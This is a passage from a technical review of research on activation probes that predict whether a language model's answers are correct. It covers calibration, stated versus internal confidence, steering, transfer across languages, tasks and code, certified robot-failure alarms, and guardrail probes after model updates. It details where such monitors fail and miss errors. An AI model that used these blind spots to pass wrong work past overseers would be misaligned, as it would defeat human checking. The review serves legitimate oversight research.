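| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
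| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The 95% interval for the probe's lead at 8B runs from just above zero to 0.019.

That lead may understate how much a probe could help an overseer. The two larger models sometimes answer NO, so separating valid conclusions from invalid ones is no longer the same as separating right answers from wrong ones. The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe was right on 52 of those questions. The probe was right on 95.0% of all 1,200 questions, so it was wrong on about 30 that the model got right. A reviewer who checked only the 82 or so answers on which the probe and the model disagreed would therefore find 52 of the model's 82 errors.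 A fair baseline would be a reviewer who checked the 82 answers whose margins were closest to the threshold.

Some of the probe's success also had little to do with logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, evidently because many of the altered conclusions sounded less plausible.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are uninformative, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with the probe to find out why. If the margin ranks cases well, the verdict is miscalibrated, and a single new threshold corrects it without internal access. If the probe ranks cases well but the margin does little better than guessing, the verdict is concealed, and only internal access can recover it. If neither does much better than guessing, the verdict is absent, at least in any form a linear probe can detect. On the logic task, the small model's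 verdicts were mostly miscalibrated and, to a small extent, concealed.

A second task tested whether the method would find no signal when there was none. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a stated final position is right. The false positions were the true end points of other paths, so no position looked wrong by itself. With four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B had a margin AUROC of 0.538 and a probe AUROC of 0.581, both close to chance. With two or three moves, which the model could only partly solve, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than any on the logic task.

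The scheme does not cover cases where the margin ranks answers in the wrong order. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, but someone with a few labelled examples could notice the problem and reverse the scores.

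The repair also depends on the prompt's wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted for one phrasing gave 77–83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63–75% on those whose offset differed by about two standard deviations.

### Stated confidence is a different output

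Probes look much more valuable when compared with a model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar used three prompts, which asked for a solution, a confidence rating from 0 to 100, or both. In Qwen2.5-7B, they fitted one linear probe to the share of 50 attempts that the model got right and another to its stated confidence. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

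They then compared the two lists of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This alone is weak evidence, because quite different weights can produce similar predictions when activation values are correlated. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each quantity. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explanatory power after they removed all ten correctness directions from the activations, and the correctness probe kept 72–96% after they removed the ten confidence directions. The two sets overlapped slightly, with a correlation of up to 0.40 between their best-matched combinations.

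When the model only rated its confidence, the direction separating high from low ratings was weakly aligned with the direction separating high from low accuracy, with a cosine of up to 0.26. The alignment was worse when the model was asked for a solution and a rating in the same reply, with the cosine falling as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suspect that the model treats effort on a hard problem as a reason for confidence, but they didn't test this.

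To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, the researchers used steering: they added a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations while the model generated text. To compute the vector, they asked the model for confidence ratings under 11 instructions ranging from very cautious to confident. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind ratings below 25% from those behind ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over questions. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B stated an average confidence of 65% without steering. Adding three quarters of the vector raised this to 99%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 23%.

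The repair combines the two findings. The correctness probe estimates the chance of success from the prompt, and isotonic regression recalibrates the estimate. Steering moves the model's stated confidence to the recalibrated estimate, using a different strength for each question. On the mathematics problems, the expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

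Steering is for people who see only the text, and an overseer with access to the activations could use the recalibrated probe directly. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was recalibrated with isotonic regression and the other methods weren't. The model's output probability had an ECE of 68 to 75 points, but an error that large comes mostly from the scale of the probabilities, and recalibration might have removed much of it.

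The measurements in the two papers don't conflict, because Villuri and colleagues tested the output margin, while Miao and Ungar tested the number a model states. These can differ widely within one model, as Kumaran (2026) shows in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence, and later had to choose whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The recalibrated output probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated as a category. Stated confidence better predicted whether the model would choose to give its answer. Once Kumaran removed the part that stated confidence shared with the output probability, the remainder had almost no relation to correctness.

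Kumaran and several colleagues had earlier found, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), that activations just after an answer explain much of the stated confidence that token probabilities don't. They took this as a sign of a richer evaluation of the answer, but the later experiment suggests that what the activations add mostly concerns commitment.

The two papers do disagree on the remedy. Miao and Ungar recommend finding the internal signal and correcting the output to match, while Villuri and colleagues conclude that access to output probabilities recovers nearly everything at the sizes they tested. The second conclusion has better support because Villuri and colleagues ran the comparison that decides it, but it may hold only for short answers. A worked solution to a mathematics problem has no single yes-or-no margin, and the model may give its final number a high probability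 merely because the number follows from mistaken working.

### Errors that a calibrated probe misses

A probe can also be well calibrated and still miss most errors. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models write out solutions to 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually with four attempts at each. They restarted the model from several points in each wrong attempt, usually eight or sixteen times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer.

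This sorted the errors into three kinds. In a capability gap, restarts almost never succeed, even from the beginning. In a near miss, restarts still succeed fairly often from the last point tested. The remaining attempts contain a fatal step, and restarts can succeed before that step but almost never after it. The table shows the share of each kind missed by a probe trained on right and wrong final answers. An error counts as missed if the probe gave the attempt at least a 0.5 probability of being correct.

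| Kind of error | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Fatal step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe's ECE was only 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model. A well-calibrated probe can still have such miss rates when most attempts are right (only 17% of the 8B model's were wrong), because a wrong answer can get the same high score as many right ones. For the 8B model, the three rates combine to an overall miss rate of about 78%. The insurance reviewer, who passes only answers scored 0.9 or above, would miss fewer errors but also check many more right answers.

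The probe's uneven performance across error types is a separate concern, because it missed four in five capability gaps, the errors that another attempt is least likely to fix. This is plausibly because the model's answer is still unsettled at the end of a near miss, while in the other two kinds of error the model reaches a wrong answer almost every time it continues. If the probe partly detects how settled an answer is, it would score those wrong answers too high.

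Probes trained on the same activations don't always show this pattern. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the activations used for the first, but labeled wrong attempts with the success rates of the restarts. With the 8B model, the first probe scored a fatal-step error above a near miss in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in 40%. The second probe's AUROC for detecting errors overall was 0.025 lower. The probes also differed in other design details, so the labels may not fully explain these results.

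Neither model's probes were good at showing a reviewer where the working went wrong. The best direct test used the 4B model and a probe trained to locate the fatal step. The probe came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the length of the working, and it didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Two technical problems may have lowered the probe's accuracy. In about half of the attempts, the activations stored for the final step came from an earlier one, and a handful of restarts gives only a rough estimate of where the fatal step is.

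### The baselines a fair test needs

A control experiment should first compare the probe with the output margin, or with the output probability when answers aren't a choice between two words. It should recalibrate both in the same way, on the same labelled answers. Adding a probe can still improve predictions based on a strong set of output-based scores. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model answered each question a second time. Four scores together predicted whether the second answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.915. They were output probability, stated confidence, the model's verdict on its own answer and a sampling-based estimate of whether it could answer the question. Adding a probe raised the AUROC to 0.934.

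The second control uses the visible text, starting with simple features such as length and format. Villuri and colleagues also had models write out conclusions freely instead of judging them. On new material, ten surface features of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the probes. With better labels, the features of the 4B model's answers scored 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probes scored 0.818 and 0.837. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and unfinished conclusions, which anyone reading the answers could see.

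Probes sometimes outperform classifiers built on surface features. Subhnil and colleagues built a classifier on eleven features of the written working, such as how often the model checks or retracts a step. It scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, while the probe scored 0.81 for both. The probe's lead was clearly above zero, but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum that would count as evidence of using the activations. A language model that reads the text well is a harder test than a list of features, as the information ceiling implies. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the same layers several times. Activations beat a word-frequency classifier on the prompt and the first 48 tokens by 0.118 AUROC. They did not beat a language model fine-tuned to read the text in comparisons across questions,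 though some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question.

Question difficulty is the third rival explanation, and it matters most for probes that work before the answer begins. In the free-writing experiment, four features such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt beat every probe at that point. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four predictors based on the question alone. On a purpose-built set of 784 factual questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B gained at most three percentage points of accuracy. On two public sets of factual questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B gained 21 to 25 points, about six times Qwen's gain on one set and twice its gain on the other. Small models can evidently differ a lot in how much their activations add, so a result for one is weak evidence about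 another.

Another way to control for difficulty is to train the probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. Over full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. The models succeeded and failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected what was hard for one model mostly worked for the others. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, using the model's own activations improved AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the three factual data sets, but gave no advantage in mathematics. A company that rents a model and can't access its activations could therefore run its customers' questions through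 an open model and train a probe on that model instead, at least for estimates made before the answer.

All of these comparisons depend on accurate labels. Villuri and colleagues first graded the free-form conclusions by keywords, then had two strong language models judge them. The share marked correct under the strict standard fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the ranking of the predictors changed. Keyword grading depends partly on an answer's length and wording, so a probe that detects length and wording will seem to detect correctness. Testing on new kinds of question doesn't expose this mistake, because the answers are graded by the same rule. Someone has to check a sample of the labels using a method that doesn't depend on length and wording in the same way.

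## Experiments that change language, task or domain

Most of the experiments so far tested a probe on new questions of the same kind as its training questions. If the insurance company opens a Swahili helpline or starts using its model to check code, the kind of question changes, and the probe can fail in two ways.

In a failure of scale, higher scores still go with a higher chance of being right, but the scores are wrong as probabilities. With the new policy terms in January, only the scale failed. The AUROC stayed at 0.8125, and subtracting 1.35 from every log-odds corrected the probabilities. In a failure of ranking, wrong answers score as high as right ones, and no remapping of the scores can separate them. If the AUROC has fallen to 0.5, recalibration can at best give every answer the base rate. The fix is then to train a new probe on the new kind of question.

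A probe's low AUROC on new questions doesn't prove that it failed to transfer, because right and wrong answers may be harder to tell apart on those questions. The fairest comparison is with a probe trained directly on the new kind of question.

### The same mathematics in ten languages

Paganelli and colleagues used DeepL to translate 3,000 English mathematics problems into Arabic, Chinese, French, Italian, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Six Qwen models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b at a low and a high reasoning setting, answered every version five times. All ten versions of a problem were kept in the same data split, so no test problem appeared in the training data in another language.

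The study compared three linear probes for each configuration, all using the last token of the prompt. The English probe trains on 2,100 English prompts, the pooled probe on 210 prompts from each of the ten languages, and the same-language probe on 2,100 prompts in the test language. The same-language probe is the baseline for judging the other two. Each cell below gives the English, pooled and same-language results in that order, averaged over the nine languages other than English.

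| Model | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.710 / 0.718 / 0.769 | 0.120 / 0.099 / 0.095 | 0.116 / 0.038 / 0.031 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.741 / 0.766 / 0.778 | 0.190 / 0.161 / 0.157 | 0.129 / 0.042 / 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.729 / 0.741 / 0.758 | 0.213 / 0.190 / 0.183 | 0.125 / 0.043 / 0.031 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.739 / 0.743 / 0.755 | 0.212 / 0.196 / 0.192 | 0.118 / 0.037 / 0.035 |
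| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.684 / 0.737 / 0.756 | 0.178 / 0.155 / 0.150 | 0.083 / 0.042 / 0.029 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.690 / 0.723 / 0.739 | 0.148 / 0.133 / 0.129 | 0.060 / 0.036 / 0.029 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 0.681 / 0.695 / 0.721 | 0.183 / 0.178 / 0.172 | 0.053 / 0.033 / 0.029 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.603 / 0.669 / 0.690 | 0.125 / 0.116 / 0.112 | 0.078 / 0.030 / 0.033 |
| Mean | 0.697 / 0.724 / 0.746 | 0.171 / 0.154 / 0.149 | 0.095 / 0.038 / 0.032 |

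Changing the language harmed the probes' ranking much less than their probabilities. On average, the English probes' AUROC was 0.049 lower than that of the same-language probes, while their ECE was three times as high. The exception is gpt-oss-20b at its high setting, where the English probe lost almost half of the same-language probe's above-chance ranking ability. Pooled training cut the ECE by 38 to 69%, depending on the model, and improved the AUROC for all eight models without using more training prompts.

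The probabilities went wrong because the models' success rates differ so much between languages. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the problems in English, about 62% in French and Italian, 32.2% in Telugu and 14.5% in Swahili, and the same score from the English probe corresponded to different success rates in different languages. The damage is larger than it appears from the Brier scores alone. Using Qwen3-4B's overall success rate in each language as the prediction for every problem in that language would have given an average Brier score of 0.226. Relative to that baseline, the English probe has a skill of 0.06, the pooled probe 0.16 and the same-language probe 0.19.

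The AUROC figures compare problems within one language, so they overstate how useful the English probe is to a reviewer whose queue mixes languages. For example, a Swahili problem might have a score of 0.6 although the model solves it only 20% of the time, while a Chinese problem has a score of 0.5 although the model solves it 60% of the time. A reviewer who starts with the lowest score would check the Chinese answer first, even though the Swahili answer is more likely to be wrong. Miscalibrated scores can therefore put problems from different languages in the wrong order, even if the ranking within each language is perfect.

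Pooled training gave good results, but all ten test languages were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe would stay calibrated in a language it wasn't trained on. The prompts were also machine translations, and people who write in Swahili may phrase a problem quite differently.

### One correction for nine languages

If only the scale of the English probes' predictions was wrong, recalibration should have fixed them. Paganelli and colleagues tested this in a routing experiment, where a system decides which of the eight configurations should answer each problem. To save computation, they made all the predictions from Qwen3-4B's activations, using a separate linear probe to predict each configuration's chance of success. They then fitted one Platt curve per probe to the pooled outcomes from the nine other languages.

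Averaged over the eight probes, recalibration lowered the ECE from 0.128 to 0.084 and the Brier score from 0.181 to 0.169. Pooled training without recalibration did better, with an ECE of 0.040 and a Brier score of 0.152. For the probe that predicts Qwen3.5-4B's success, recalibration raised the ECE from 0.133 to 0.141. A single curve for all nine languages can't lower a Swahili score without also lowering an equal Chinese score. Separate curves could correct the scale of the scores in each language, given labelled answers in all nine, but not their ranking. The AUROC within each language would still average 0.684, compared with 0.734 for the pooled probes.

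The router chooses the configuration with the highest value of $\hat p - \lambda c$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted chance of success, $c$ is the estimated cost, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost. The table shows the results with $\lambda = 0$, which solved the most problems on the validation data.

| Router | Problems solved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always gpt-oss-20b, high | 85.9% | – |
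| English probes | 80.8% | 33.7% |
| English probes, recalibrated | 85.0% | 10.8% |
| Pooled probes | 86.6% | 13.0% |

The English router saved money because its badly scaled scores led it to pick cheaper and weaker models. With $\lambda = 0$ it ignores cost and should pick whichever model is most likely to succeed. Ranking problems well for each model isn't enough, because the router compares scores between models. Recalibration recovered most of the lost accuracy at this setting, but over the whole range of $\lambda$ it closed only 26% of the gap to the pooled router (95% interval 10 to 39%). The pooled router's lead of 0.7 points over always using the strongest model is well within the margin of error. The evidence for its saving is stronger, although the costs are estimated from each model's memory use. With $\lambda$ at 0.10, it saved 22.9% and solved 85.5% of the problems.

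### From one question set to another

Probes fail much more badly when the subject changes along with the difficulty. Yang and colleagues trained probes to estimate a model's success rate on each question. They trained one probe on each of seven question sets and tested each probe on all seven. They measured the squared error of the estimates, so a perfect estimate scores 0.

The model gpt-oss-20b correctly answers 3.9% of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 95.8% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A probe trained on SimpleQA had a squared error of 0.853 on GSM8K, compared with 0.029 for one trained on GSM8K itself. Always predicting 0.039, the success rate on SimpleQA, would have given an error of at least $(0.958-0.039)^2 = 0.844$, so the probe evidently did little more than repeat the success rate from its training data. A probe trained on GSM8K had an error of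 0.863 on SimpleQA. Adding a constant to the log-odds would remove most of such an error, so these are mainly failures of scale, but a squared error can't show whether the probes still ranked answers usefully. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which uses probes to teach models to state calibrated confidence on factual questions, reports that its probe's ranking carried over to a standard set of mathematics problems but its probability scale didn't.

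Some transfers in the same appendix went well, even between sets of very different difficulty. Qwen3-8B solves 83% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 21% of the harder AIME problems. Its probe trained on MATH problems had an error of 0.077 on AIME, compared with 0.058 for one trained on older AIME problems. Always predicting the AIME success rate would have given an error of roughly 0.11, judging from the other figures Yang and colleagues report. The probe trained on MATH must therefore have responded to the difficulty of the new problems. Although there were only 90 AIME problems, this is good evidence that a large change in the base rate doesn't always ruin a probe.

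Training probes on a mixture of subjects gave uneven results. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on trivia and school mathematics had a lower error on general exam questions (0.082) than a probe trained on exam questions (0.088). For Qwen3-8B, adding trivia to the school mathematics roughly doubled the error on MATH-500, from 0.068 to 0.138. The success Paganelli and colleagues had with pooled languages may not carry over to pooled subjects.

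### What carries over from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied only ranking, using a very simple probe. They record a model's activations at the last token of each question, average them separately for the questions it goes on to answer correctly and incorrectly, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

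They computed the direction from general trivia for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it to other questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same trivia, using a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of each question's text instead of the activations. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test questions | Direction in activations | Classifier on question text |
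|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Story problems (GSM8K) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On familiar trivia, the text classifier did better than the activation direction for five of the six models, so a test on that set alone would have given little reason to use activations. The direction's advantage appeared only when the questions changed. It extended from facts to simple sums such as 5 plus 2, but disappeared on story problems, which need several steps of reasoning. Even on simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence ranked its answers better than the direction did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835.

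The direction computed from trivia questions failed to rank story problems the model got right above those it got wrong, and adding more trivia questions did not fix this. The model's internal states did contain the relevant information, because a direction computed from story problems worked reasonably well on other story problems. But directions computed from the specialised sets were mostly at right angles to one another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may rely on different internal checks. Some directions may also reflect quirks of one question set that happen to correlate with right answers there.

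Retraining may require little labelled data. On trivia, 160 labelled questions were enough to find a robust direction, and 2,560 matched the result from the full set of more than 48,000. A company that can label a few hundred answers in a new subject might do better to compute a new direction than to recalibrate the old scores.

### Judging code

The clearest failures of ranking come from programming. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then answer Yes or No to whether each program was correct. The researchers ran tests to check the programs. They trained some probes to predict whether the program was correct and others to predict whether the model's verdict was correct. The two differ when a model rejects a faulty program, because the verdict is right but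 the program is wrong. The verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and faulty programs) of only 57 to 74%.

One experiment switched the programming language between Python, C++ and Java, drawing on the same set of problems. The other switched the benchmark between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder. The last column gives the share of the yardstick probe's AUROC above 0.5 that the transferred probe kept.

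| Prediction and change | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the new data | Output confidence | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, new programming language | 0.668 | 0.761 | 0.643 | 64% |
| Verdict, puzzles to practical tasks | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.552 | none |
| Verdict, practical tasks to puzzles | 0.516 | 0.699 | 0.669 | 8% |
| Program, new programming language | 0.790 | 0.878 | 0.755 | 77% |
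| Program, puzzles to practical tasks | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.650 | 83% |
| Program, practical tasks to puzzles | 0.697 | 0.844 | 0.815 | 57% |

Output confidence is the probability the model gives to its answer. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.64 when the programming language changed, because it needs no training and so there is little that could fail to transfer. The verdict probe's lead over it shrank from 0.117 to 0.025. When the benchmark changed, the probe fell well below output confidence. Recalibration could not have helped, because the probe's AUROC was 0.480, slightly worse than random.

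For gpt-oss-20b the drop is even larger, from 0.829 on the puzzles to 0.478 on the practical tasks. The comparison with a probe trained on the practical tasks is most needed here, because that probe reached only 0.507, so there was hardly any signal for a transferred probe to find.

Predictions about the programs transferred much better, especially from puzzles to practical tasks. But a probe is a doubtful choice for programs, because output confidence needs no labels and did about as well on the practical tasks and far better on the puzzles. These results concern only ranking, as Campos and colleagues don't report calibration.

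### Hard problems and wrong answers

Some of the good transfer comes from detecting hard problems rather than wrong answers, as with P(IK), which scores a question before the model answers it. For example, if a model attempts two programming problems ten times each, it might get nine attempts right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A predictor could give every attempt at the easy problem 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Of the 100 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, the right attempt scores higher in 81, ties in 18 and scores lower in 1, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The AUROC within each problem is only 0.5, because all attempts at the same problem get the same score.

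Campos and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-Coder's activations at the last token of the problem, before the model had written any code. Its pooled AUROC for program correctness was 0.891, slightly above the 0.886 of a probe used when the model judged the finished program, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.514. Reading the activations at the last token of the code instead raised the within-problem figure to 0.620 and left the pooled one nearly unchanged, at 0.895. When the programming language changed, every method's within-problem AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64, while the pooled figures ranged from 0.67 to 0.81.

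The insurance reviewer usually has one answer per question, so the pooled figure is the relevant one. Someone choosing the best of ten programs needs the within-problem figure, and can expect little help from any of these methods.

### Searching for what controls the verdict

A probe may fail on new data because it relies on features that merely accompany right answers in its training set. To address this, Campos and colleagues adapted a method that Huang and colleagues had developed for natural-language tasks. The method searches for the part of the activations that controls the model's verdict, in the hope that this part will work the same way in a new setting.

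The search uses pairs of programs that the model judged correctly. The researchers run the model on a base program $b$ and a source program $s$, and replace part of the base's activations with the source's:

$$h_{b\leftarrow s} = h_b + RR^\top(h_s-h_b).$$

The columns of $R$ are six perpendicular directions, so $RR^\top$ selects the part of the difference that lies along them and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activations. Training adjusts $R$ until the model gives the base program the source's verdict, whether or not that changes the answer. The resulting six-dimensional space is called a causally localised subspace. A small probe then uses only a program's six coordinates in this subspace, and the score is the probe's confidence that they indicate Yes or No.

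When the programming language changed, the six-coordinate probe's AUROC on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts fell only from 0.758 to 0.728, while the ordinary probe's fell from 0.761 to 0.668. On average, the six-coordinate probe beat the best other method by 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). The small size of the subspace doesn't explain the gain, because random six-dimensional subspaces reached only 0.48 to 0.61. A more elaborate version, which scored a program by transplanting its coordinates into 16 others and observing the answers, did no better and needed 16 extra runs of the model.

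On gpt-oss-20b the method brought no advantage. In the layers where the swap produced the intended verdict 91 to 95% of the time, the probe's AUROC under language change was 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random subspaces. Two earlier layers, where the swap worked only 54 to 64% of the time, gave 0.56 to 0.68. This can happen because a subspace can control the verdict without containing information about whether the verdict is right. A subspace that held only the final Yes or No would pass the swapping test perfectly but be useless for finding mistakes. An overseer therefore can't use the swapping test to choose a subspace, and Campos and colleagues instead chose layers by how well the probe predicted correctness on held-out data.

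The gain was narrow even for Qwen3-Coder. When the six-coordinate probe was trained on puzzles and tested on practical tasks, its score dropped to 0.485, about as low as the ordinary probe's. In the other direction it reached 0.695, far above the ordinary probe but close to plain output confidence. It was not significantly better than the best ordinary method at predicting whether programs were correct.

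### Certified alarm rates on unfamiliar tasks

An overseer might prefer a guarantee about error rates to a probability. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to provide such a guarantee for robots. The models they monitor turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. A small recurrent network computes a failure score from the model's activations at every step, and an alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold.

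The threshold must meet both a maximum rate of false alarms on successful attempts and a minimum rate of early detections, meaning alarms that come before the failure. For each candidate threshold, the researchers count both on a calibration set and apply a strict binomial test. With at least 90% probability, every threshold that passes meets both targets on new attempts at the same mix of tasks. If none passes, the procedure does not select a threshold. The researchers ran it 14 times on simulated tasks, holding out different tasks or training on different data. The table gives the average rates over the runs in which a threshold passed, with false alarms first and early detections second.

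| Targets | Runs certified | Actual rates, seen tasks | Actual rates, unseen tasks | Runs meeting each target on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≤15% / ≥15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% / 39.2% | 9.8% / 27.1% | 86% / 71% |
| ≤20% / ≥35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% / 58.1% | 15.5% / 37.0% | 71% / 57% |
| ≤30% / ≥45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% / 68.2% | 24.5% / 50.6% | 86% / 57% |
| ≤50% / ≥65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% / 84.5% | 59.2% / 77.6% | 40% / 90% |

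On seen tasks, both targets held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the proof no longer applies, and the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86% of certified runs. Much of that robustness comes from the strict test, which keeps the false-alarm rate far enough below its target on seen tasks that the rate can rise by half or more before exceeding it. At the 20% target, a simple conformal threshold had an average false-alarm rate of 19.2% on seen tasks and 37.2% on unseen ones. The comparison with the certified runs is uneven because the conformal threshold had to cover all 14 runs, and its guarantee applies to the average over calibration sets, not to each run. The percentages are rough because the 14 runs involve only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

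The robot probe had both kinds of failure. With a few labeled attempts at the new tasks, someone can raise the threshold to bring false alarms back down, but the probe will then miss more failures. Podolinsky and colleagues also measured the average early-detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It fell from about 68% to 40% on new tasks, and from 68% to 39% when the new tasks required a skill absent from training. The best rival learned detector scored 30% on that last test.

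The two certified rates also put a floor under the share of alarms that are real. If a share $\pi$ of attempts fail, at least

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

of the attempts that set off an alarm are failures, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm target and $\beta$ the detection target. For targets of 20% and 35%, and the failure rates in the calibration data, the floor is about 71%. But $\pi$ can change with the tasks, which makes this another number that an overseer would have to re-estimate after a shift.

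The procedure abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the targets, and in all 14 when the false-alarm target was 10%. That target was strict for so little data, because a threshold could pass only if it raised at most one false alarm among the 66 to 90 successful calibration attempts. Abstaining is more useful than returning a threshold that can't be guaranteed to meet the targets. However, the procedure decides whether to abstain before deployment, using only seen tasks, so it gives no warning when a robot that passed is later given a new task.

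## Experiments that change the model under a fixed probe

Changing the model can make a probe unreliable even if the questions stay the same. Suppose the supplier of the insurance model releases an improved version. The probe's weights, the recalibration and the reviewer's threshold of 0.9 stay the same, but the activations now come from a model the probe wasn't fitted to.

If the new version's activations for an answer differ from the old ones by a list of numbers $d$, the raw score changes by $w\cdot d$. Suppose the change is +0.5 for every answer. An answer that used to score 1.7 (a confidence of about 0.85) now scores 2.2 (a confidence of 0.90), so the reviewer lets it through. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers hasn't changed.

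Most experiments on this problem use guardrail probes, which flag harmful prompts instead of wrong answers. Developers often choose a guardrail's threshold by its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags, so researchers can easily measure the damage by running the same harmless prompts through both versions of the model and counting the flags.

### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim did this for 16 pairs of publicly released models with up to 9 billion parameters. In most of the first seven pairs, a base model, which only continues text, became an instruct model, which follows instructions. In most of the other nine, an instruct model received a later update. They tested two of the pairs with two sets of prompts each, which makes 18 test cells.

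For each cell they trained five linear probes on the older model, each with 3,200 prompts. They set each probe's threshold so that about 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reached it, then applied the same probes and thresholds to the newer model. To limit the role of luck, they used 1,000 different splits between the prompts that set the threshold and those that tested it. The table shows six of the 18 cells. The second column is the average ratio of the newer model's false-alarm rate to the older model's.

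| Update | False alarms, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one instruct training stage to the next | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
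| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

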